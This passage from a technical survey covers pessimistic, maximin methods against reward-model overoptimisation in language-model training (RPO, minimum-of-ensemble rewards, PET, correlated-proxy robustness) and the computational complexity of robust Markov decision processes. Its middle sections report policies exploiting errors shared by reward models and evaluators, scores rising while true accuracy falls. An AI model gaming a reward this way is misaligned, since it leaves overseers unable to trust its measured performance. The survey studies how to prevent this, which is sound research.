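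Because the KL penalty makes the best reply to the adversary's reward unique, that reply can't have a security level of 0, as it could in the one-state problem. But the rewards that a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex set, so the equivalence may fail in practice.

A small example shows the effect of the supervised term. Three answers $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison favours $a$ over $b$. DPO can minimise its loss by never giving $b$, however it divides the probability between $a$ and $c$. It may give $c$ half the time, although the original model gave it only 10% of the time. With $a$ as the baseline's answer, RPO always gives $a$, and would still do so if $c$ were the best answer.

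Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models with about 7 billion parameters. They used the preferred answers in the data as the baseline and kept DPO's other settings.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the other method | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

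RPO was better on every measure, but the gains were small. GPT-4 judged 150 pairs for the first row, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither win rate differs clearly from 50%. The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from protection against bad rewards and how much from imitating good answers. Other researchers had already added similar supervised terms without the adversarial justification.

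### Taking the lowest score in an ensemble

A simpler approach is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) does. This prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, whereas a single faulty model can make the average too high.

Taking the lowest reward in the ensemble separately for each answer turns the ensemble into a rectangular set. This is more cautious than choosing one worst model for the whole policy, but it protects the policy even if each model is right about only some of the answers.

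The models' scores, like the rewards in any set, need a common zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets one in a DPO-style method. Each language model in an ensemble implies a reward for every answer, and the method subtracts that model's average reward over other answers to the same prompt before taking the minimum across the ensemble.

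Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, object that an ensemble requires several large models in memory. They use a single reward model, put an ellipsoid around its last-layer weights, and choose one worst reward for the whole policy, measured against reference answers. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately, and report better results on dialogue and summarisation. But the matrix that defines their ellipsoid is built from the features of individual answers rather than the differences between compared answers. If both answers in every pair share a feature, the method treats that feature's weight as well estimated, although the comparisons give no information about it. Subtracting the reference answers fixes this only if they have the same amount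 of that feature as the policy's answers.

### Errors that every reward model shares

If five models each overrated a certain kind of bad answer independently with probability 20%, all five would do so only 0.03% of the time. But a search through 10,000 such answers would still find about three. Reward models trained on the same comparisons also tend to make the same mistakes. If every model's score contains the same error, so does the minimum:

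$$\min_k\,(r^{\circ}+e+e_k)=r^{\circ}+e+\min_k e_k ,$$

where $r^{\circ}$ is the true reward, $e$ the shared error and $e_k$ the error of model $k$ alone.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles outperformed single reward models, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds rather than only different fine-tuning seeds. But language models still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise analyses averaging and concludes that disagreement between judges gives no information about an error they share.

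*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a language model on school mathematics problems using a combined score from several evaluating models. The combined score was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the score kept rising while accuracy fell, as had happened with one evaluator. Neither averaging the scores nor taking the lowest can reject a wrong solution that all the evaluators rate highly.

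### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

A common way to use a reward model without further training is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model generates $n$ answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the true reward of the selected answer typically rises with $n$ and then falls, and proposes tuning how hard the system optimises. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the score of answers that are unusual for the model.

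Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use best-of-$n$ sampling to find the errors and then train them away. Each round of their method, PET, has three steps:

1. Sample $n$ answers to each prompt and select the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower the selected answer's score relative to a reference answer.
3. Keep the reward model consistent with the human comparisons by including the prediction loss in the same update.

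On a standard set of Reddit summaries, best-of-$n$ sampling beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. This is good evidence that pessimism removed errors the sampler had been exploiting, although the human summaries still won more often.

Xu and colleagues also argue that a KL penalty adds unnecessary pessimism, because it excludes good policies that differ a lot from the data. In their tests, a policy trained on the pessimistic reward without the penalty moved far from the data and performed about as well as or better than DPO and RPO. On film reviews, where the true reward was known, it clearly beat the baselines. But their theorem covers only best-of-$n$ sampling. A new policy trained on the finished reward model without the KL penalty can be a best reply to that model without being maximin. Its outputs may also reveal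 errors that $n$ samples from the original model did not.

### Every reward that correlates with a proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines the reward set from a proxy reward $h$ and a reference policy. The set contains every reward whose correlation with $h$ on the reference policy's state-action pairs is $c$. This definition doesn't use comparisons directly, but the proxy can be a reward model learned from them. The method also works for decisions with many steps.

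Scale the frequencies to sum to 1, and scale the proxy and all candidate rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Each candidate then has the form $c\,h+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$, where $u$ is uncorrelated with $h$. Let $G$ be the new policy's average proxy reward and let

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

measure how far its frequencies have moved. Of this total, $G^2$ comes from movement in the direction of the proxy. The adversary chooses $u$ to oppose the rest, so the guarantee is

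$$c\,G-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

The policy is guaranteed to beat the reference policy only if $G^2$ exceeds $(1-c^2)\chi^2$. At $c=0.4$, more than 84% of the movement, as measured by $\chi^2$, must be in the direction of the proxy. The safest change is to raise each state-action pair's frequency by a percentage proportional to its proxy reward, which makes $G^2=\chi^2$ and guarantees a gain of $cG$. If the policy visits a pair that the reference policy never visits, the correlation doesn't constrain that pair's true reward, so the worst-case gain is minus infinity.

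Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and tomato watering, and on a language model. In the language model test, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion supplied the "true" reward. They used five random seeds and compared the method with ORPO, an earlier method that optimises the proxy but penalises departures from the reference policy's frequencies.

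The maximin policies had higher worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. The higher worst-case returns are expected, because the test used the same correlation as each policy's training. The scores also exclude runs that visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, and the guarantee does not cover those runs. An ensemble baseline for the language model improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than the maximin policy.

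In a further, more informative test in the traffic and pandemic simulations, Liu, Sun and Zheng kept the trained policies fixed and scored them on 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlation levels. These rewards used features of the true reward, some of which were missing in training. The maximin policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlation levels.

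They also worried that a set that was too broad might make the policy overcautious, so they tried restricting it to weighted sums of the proxy's features. This improved the policy's worst-case performance over such rewards, but the advantage shrank when the true reward used other features. Liu, Sun and Zheng know of no principled way to choose $c$ when the true reward is hidden. If $c$ is too high, the set excludes the true reward, while a low $c$ keeps the policy close to the reference even if the proxy is good.

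## Problems the linear program cannot solve

The linear program for a polytope of rewards works because the planner can choose any point of $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ is known exactly. A planner restricted to deterministic stationary policies can use only the corners of $\mathcal{Q}$. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, so is $\mathcal{Q}$. Either change can make the maximin problem very hard, although some restrictions on the uncertainty in the transition probabilities keep it manageable.

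### Planning without randomisation

Randomisation is not always acceptable. Grand-Clément mentions healthcare, where the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. It would be hard to explain to practitioners why the treatment was chosen at random.

In the two-state example with $2a+b\ge3$, forbidding randomisation lowers the best stationary guarantee from 1.5 to 0. An agent that tracks time could restore the guarantee to 1.5 by staying once and then going. But tracking time doesn't help in a process that runs through separate stages, because the state already shows the time.

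*Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) studies processes of this kind. The planner receives a reward only in the final state. Each final state has a nominal reward and a lower alternative, and the adversary can lower at most $k$ of them. For randomised policies, the joint program for polytopes still works, because the worst cases stay the same if we let each reward fall by any fraction of its maximum drop, provided the fractions add up to at most $k$.

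For deterministic policies, Wu and colleagues prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard, even with two stages and $k=1$. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if all the numbers in the input are small. The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, which is to decide whether $3n$ whole numbers $b_i$ that add up to $nB$ can be split into $n$ groups that each add up to $B$.

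The puzzle becomes an MDP in which the planner first moves at random to one of $3n$ states, reaching state $i$ with probability $b_i/(nB)$. In each of these states, the planner picks one of $n$ final states. Every final state pays 1, but the adversary lowers the reward to 0 in the one the planner is most likely to reach. The planner can therefore guarantee $1-1/n$ only if it reaches every final state with probability exactly $1/n$. A deterministic policy that does this solves the puzzle.

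A randomised planner can pick a final state uniformly at random without solving the puzzle. For example, with two final states and the numbers 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, this guarantees 1/2. The best deterministic policy sends the 7 to one final state and the 1s to the other, which guarantees 5/12.

For the two-stage case with $k=1$, Wu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a policy whose worst-case reward is at least $1/(5+\varepsilon)$ of the best that any deterministic policy can guarantee, for any $\varepsilon>0$. The algorithm combines two simplified versions of the problem, one based on covering a knapsack and the other on assigning jobs to machines. Which works better depends on how much of the nominal reward the adversary can destroy. With more stages and a larger $k$, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP.

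A planner can still try a mixed-integer program. It adds to the joint program a variable $I(s,a)$, equal to 0 or 1, for each state-action pair, with the constraints

$$\mu(s,a)\le\frac{I(s,a)}{1-\gamma},\qquad \sum_a I(s,a)=1 .$$

A mixed-integer program may be practical for small problems. If the transition probabilities of up to $k$ state-action pairs can deviate too, Wu and colleagues show that the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" Under standard assumptions, $\Sigma_2^p$-hard problems have no mixed-integer program of polynomial size. Even with $k=2$, it is NP-hard to tell whether any deterministic policy has a guarantee above 0.

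### Uncertain transitions

Suppose that "go" in the two-state example works with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the agent in A. An agent that stays with probability $z$ at each visit to A has a return of

$$\frac{2\big(za+(1-z)\,q\,b\big)}{1+(1-z)\,q}.$$

The return is still linear in $a$ and $b$, but $q$ also appears in the denominator, because every failed attempt gives the agent another visit to A. An agent that always tries to go earns 0 at $q=0$ and $b$ at $q=1$. At $q=1/2$ it earns $2b/3$, as in the earlier example with an unreliable "go", whereas the average of those two returns is $b/2$. In larger problems, the formula contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on the transition probabilities.

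The argument that a stationary policy is enough also fails, because the planner can learn about the transitions from the states it visits. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0. Both states then lead back to the start. With $\gamma=0.9$, a planner that doesn't know which action is which can guarantee 2.37 by tossing a coin at every choice. If it tosses a coin only for the first choice, remembers which state that action led to, and uses this to choose the good state from then on, it guarantees 4.29. As with visible rewards, the advantage disappears if the adversary can also choose mixtures, since it can then make both actions reach the good state half the time.

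Even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard when the set of transition probabilities is a convex polytope. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues in which the planner has no choices. The states are the $n$ vertices of a graph, and the adversary chooses the probability of moving along each edge. The probabilities of moving into each vertex must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of moving out of it. Each visit to the starting vertex gives a reward of 1, so the adversary tries to keep the process away for as long as possible. The planner's return cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can bring it down to that value only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every other vertex exactly once before returning to the start. Deciding whether a graph has such a cycle is NP-hard.

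### What rectangular sets restore

The condition on the moves into a vertex links the transition probabilities of different states. An $s$-rectangular set has no such links, so the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, it can also choose independently for each action.

With an $s$-rectangular set, finding the worst case for a fixed policy $\pi$ becomes an ordinary MDP for the adversary. It has the same states, and the adversary's actions in state $s$ are the possible transition probabilities $P_s$ out of that state. Dynamic programming then gives the worst-case values, which satisfy

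$$v(s)=\min_{P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s' \mid a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

This only requires the set to be closed and bounded. If the set is also convex, Grand-Clément shows that the order of play doesn't matter and that a single stationary policy is maximin from every starting state. The proof applies the minimax theorem to the one-step problem in each state, because the full return is not convex in the transition probabilities. For $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, convexity is unnecessary and a deterministic stationary policy is enough.

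The rectangular theory gives a more pessimistic guarantee. In the two-state example with $2a+b\ge3$, let $q$ lie between $2/3$ and 1. The worst cases for a stationary policy are $(a,b)=(1.5,0)$ with $q=1$ and $(0,3)$ with $q=2/3$. Setting the two returns equal gives $z\approx0.60$ and a guarantee of about 1.27. A planner that uses the rectangular theory has to drop the condition $2a+b\ge3$ because that condition links the rewards in A and B, and the planner's guarantee then falls to 0.

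Some sets that link states are still tractable. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write each transition distribution as a weighted average of $r$ underlying distributions:

$$P(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, and the adversary chooses the factors $w_i$. Any set of transition probabilities can be written in this form with a separate factor for every state-action pair, so the form alone doesn't make the problem easier. Goyal and Grand-Clement also assume that the adversary chooses each factor independently of the others, which they call $r$-rectangularity. This assumption lets them compute a maximin policy efficiently and show that some maximin policy is deterministic.

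In the experiments, this policy had better worst-case and nominal returns than a policy planned for an $s$-rectangular set. The links between states can't explain the gain in worst-case return, because Grand-Clément shows that when rewards don't depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst case over an $r$-rectangular set as over the smallest $(s,a)$-rectangular set containing it. The $s$-rectangular set in the experiments must therefore have allowed transitions that this smallest set excludes. Grand-Clément suggests it may be easier to work with rectangular sets directly.

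### Rewards that depend on the next state

When a reward depends on the next state, a planner who knows the transitions can replace it with its average. If both are uncertain, this average is a product of two unknowns:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,r(s,a,s').$$

To illustrate the problem, Grand-Clément uses an action that leads either back to $s_0$ or on to $s_1$. In one model, the action always leads to $s_0$ and all its rewards are 0. In the other, it always leads to $s_1$, with a reward of 1 for that transition. A convex set that contains both models also contains their weighted averages. If the second model has weight $\lambda$, the action leads to $s_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and gives a reward of $\lambda$ when it does, so its expected reward is $\lambda^2$.

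The planner's return depends only on the expected reward and the transition probabilities. The possible pairs of expected reward and probability of moving on are $(\lambda^2,\lambda)$, which form a curve. This set of pairs is not convex, even though the original set was. The pair $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ lies halfway between the pairs for the two original models, but it is not on the curve because the expected reward at $\lambda=\tfrac12$ is $\tfrac14$.

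The order of play can matter again when rewards depend on the next state and are uncertain together with the transition probabilities. Let $\gamma=0$, and suppose that $a_1$ leads on with probability $\lambda$. Its reward is 1 if it leads back and $1-\lambda$ if it leads on, so its expected reward is $1-\lambda^2$. The other action, $a_2$, gives a reward of $\lambda$. All the rewards and probabilities are linear in $\lambda$, so the original set is convex, and only one state is uncertain. A planner who moves first can guarantee 0.5 by choosing each action with probability 0.5, and the worst cases are $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$. An adversary who moves first does best by choosing $\lambda\approx0.62$, where both actions give an expected reward of about 0.62. The two values differ, so there is no saddle point.

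Grand-Clément also shows that finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in this setting, even for an $s$-rectangular polytope, and acknowledges using ChatGPT to find the proof. The proof starts from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph has at least $k$ vertices that are all connected to one another. Let $A$ be the graph's adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of connected vertices and 0 elsewhere.

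The planner starts in $s_0$ and has only one action, which leads to a vertex of the graph, where the process stops. The adversary chooses the probabilities $x_j$ of landing on each vertex, and the reward for landing on vertex $j$ is minus the total probability of its neighbours, $-(Ax)_j$. These rewards are linear in $x$, so the set is a polytope. The expected return is

$$-\sum_j x_j\,(Ax)_j=-x^{\top}Ax .$$

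The lowest possible return is $-1+1/\omega$, by a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique. The adversary can reach it by spreading the probability evenly over that clique. In a triangle, each vertex then has probability 1/3 and its neighbours have a total of 2/3, so the return is $-2/3$. If we remove one edge, the largest clique has two vertices and the lowest return is $-1/2$. Computing the lowest return therefore also gives the size of the largest clique.

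The difficulty disappears if rewards don't depend on the next state, because $\hat r$ is then the reward itself and the set stays convex. Grand-Clément notes that most papers on joint uncertainty make this assumption, although it restricts the model. Alternatively, if the adversary chooses rewards and transitions independently of each other, and separately for each state-action pair, a deterministic stationary policy is enough even when the sets aren't convex. The worst case may still be hard to compute, since the adversary may have to minimise a product of two unknown vectors.

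### Weighing an estimate against the worst case

With uncertain rewards, a planner can maximise a weighted sum of the nominal return and the security level by shrinking the reward set towards the estimate. This doesn't work when the transitions are uncertain, because the average of two returns is generally not the return under the average transition probabilities. Xu and Mannor give an example in which the best policy isn't Markovian: its choice of action depends on how the planner reached the current state.

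The process starts in $s_1$ and moves to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 1/2 each. Under the estimate, $s_2$ leads to a reward of 10, but in the worst case it leads to $s_5$. State $s_3$ always leads to $s_5$. In $s_5$, the planner can take a safe action that gives a reward of 5 or a risky one that gives 8 under the estimate and 4 in the worst case. The planner maximises the sum of its return under the estimate and its worst-case return.

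If the process went through $s_3$, the safe action contributes $5+5=10$ to the sum and the risky one $8+4=12$, so the planner should take the risky action. If it went through $s_2$, the nominal return is 10 for either action in $s_5$, because under the estimate the process never reaches $s_5$ from $s_2$. The choice then affects only the worst case, where the safe action gives 5 and the risky one 4, so the planner should take the safe action.

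| Policy in $s_5$ | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Safe after $s_2$, risky after $s_3$ | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Randomising in $s_5$ without regard to the path gives a sum of at most 13. The uncertain transitions in $s_2$ and $s_5$ are independent and each lies in an interval, so the set is convex and rectangular, but rectangularity makes a stationary policy sufficient only when the objective is the worst case alone. The weighted sum adds expectations under two different sets of transition probabilities, and the path shows which of the two still matters.

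In this example, the planner needs to remember only one earlier state, but in general the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Xu and Mannor conclude that the problem may be intractable, but they don't prove it. Grand-Clément reports a related result, that maximising the plain average of a policy's returns in two known MDPs is NP-hard if their transitions differ. If only their rewards differ, the planner can average the rewards.

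### Exact results for rectangular sets

Two papers from 2026 examine how hard it is to solve rectangular problems exactly. Both describe the sets by linear inequalities, which can be far shorter than a list of their corners.

Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, assume the rewards are known and ask whether some policy has a guarantee of at least a given number. For an $(s,a)$-rectangular polytope, they use a linear program to compute the worst case of a deterministic stationary policy in polynomial time. This lets them check a proposed policy quickly, so the question is in NP. If the discount factor is fixed, policy iteration also finds the best policy in polynomial time.

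Fixing the discount factor $\gamma$ is a real restriction. The known bounds on running time grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a discount factor of 0.999999 takes only six decimal places to write down but makes this number a million. Suilen and Pérez show that if $\gamma$ is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would give one for parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

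Zhong and Ye also allow uncertain rewards, and their constraints can link a state-action pair's reward to its transition probabilities. Their reward variable is the expected reward, so the $\lambda^2$ problem doesn't arise. The clique example is outside their model because its expected reward is quadratic in the transition probabilities.

The obvious way to extend the value program fails. It would require $v(s)$ to be at least the worst-case value of every action:

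$$v(s)\ \ge\ \min_{(r,p)}\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

The right side is a minimum of linear functions of $v$, so it is concave, and the points above a concave function don't generally form a convex set. Zhong and Ye instead encode a finite sequence of policy-iteration steps in one linear program. Its solutions give the exact maximin value and every stationary policy that is maximin from all starting states. For a fixed discount factor, the program's size is polynomial in the input size.

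With a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations also provably doesn't depend on how many digits the inputs have for several common sets, including those that place an interval around each transition probability and those within a Wasserstein distance of an estimate. An algorithm with this property for every set in the model would give one for linear programming in general, and whether such an algorithm exists is another open problem. If the discount factor is part of the input, an exact linear program that a computer could construct and use in polynomial time would also solve parity games in polynomial time.

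For $s$-rectangular sets, the optimum itself can rule out such a program. In an example from Grand-Clément, the planner wants to leave a state that pays nothing, and $\gamma=1/2$. Action $a_1$ succeeds with probability $p$ and is worth 1 when it does, while $a_2$ succeeds with probability $1-p$ and is worth 2. The adversary can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. If the planner plays $a_1$ with probability $x$, its guarantee is

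$$\min\Big(\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x},\ \frac{2x}{1+x}\Big),$$

which is highest when $x^2+2x-2=0$, at $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$. A linear program with rational data has a rational solution whenever it has an optimum at a corner, so it can't return this number. Zhong and Ye prove that no such program can give the optimum even after a linear conversion with rational coefficients. Suilen and Pérez show that the threshold question for $s$-rectangular polytopes is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In practice, dynamic programming can still get as close to the optimum as the planner likes.

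| Setting | Policy class needed | Known complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Polytope of rewards, known transitions | Stationary, randomised | Polynomial, with one linear program |
| Budgeted rewards, randomisation forbidden | Deterministic by assumption | Strongly NP-hard with two stages and one deviating reward |
| Budgeted transitions, randomisation forbidden | Deterministic by assumption | $\Sigma_2^p$-hard |
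| $(s,a)$-rectangular polytope of transitions | Stationary, deterministic | Polynomial for a fixed discount factor; otherwise in NP and at least as hard as parity games |
| $s$-rectangular polytope of transitions | Stationary, randomised, possibly with irrational probabilities | In PSPACE |
| General convex set of transitions | May depend on the history | NP-hard even to evaluate one policy |
| $s$-rectangular polytope of transitions and next-state rewards | No general guarantee that a stationary policy is enough | NP-hard even to evaluate one policy |
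| Weighted nominal and worst-case return, uncertain transitions | May depend on the history | No efficient general method known; averaging two known MDPs is already NP-hard |
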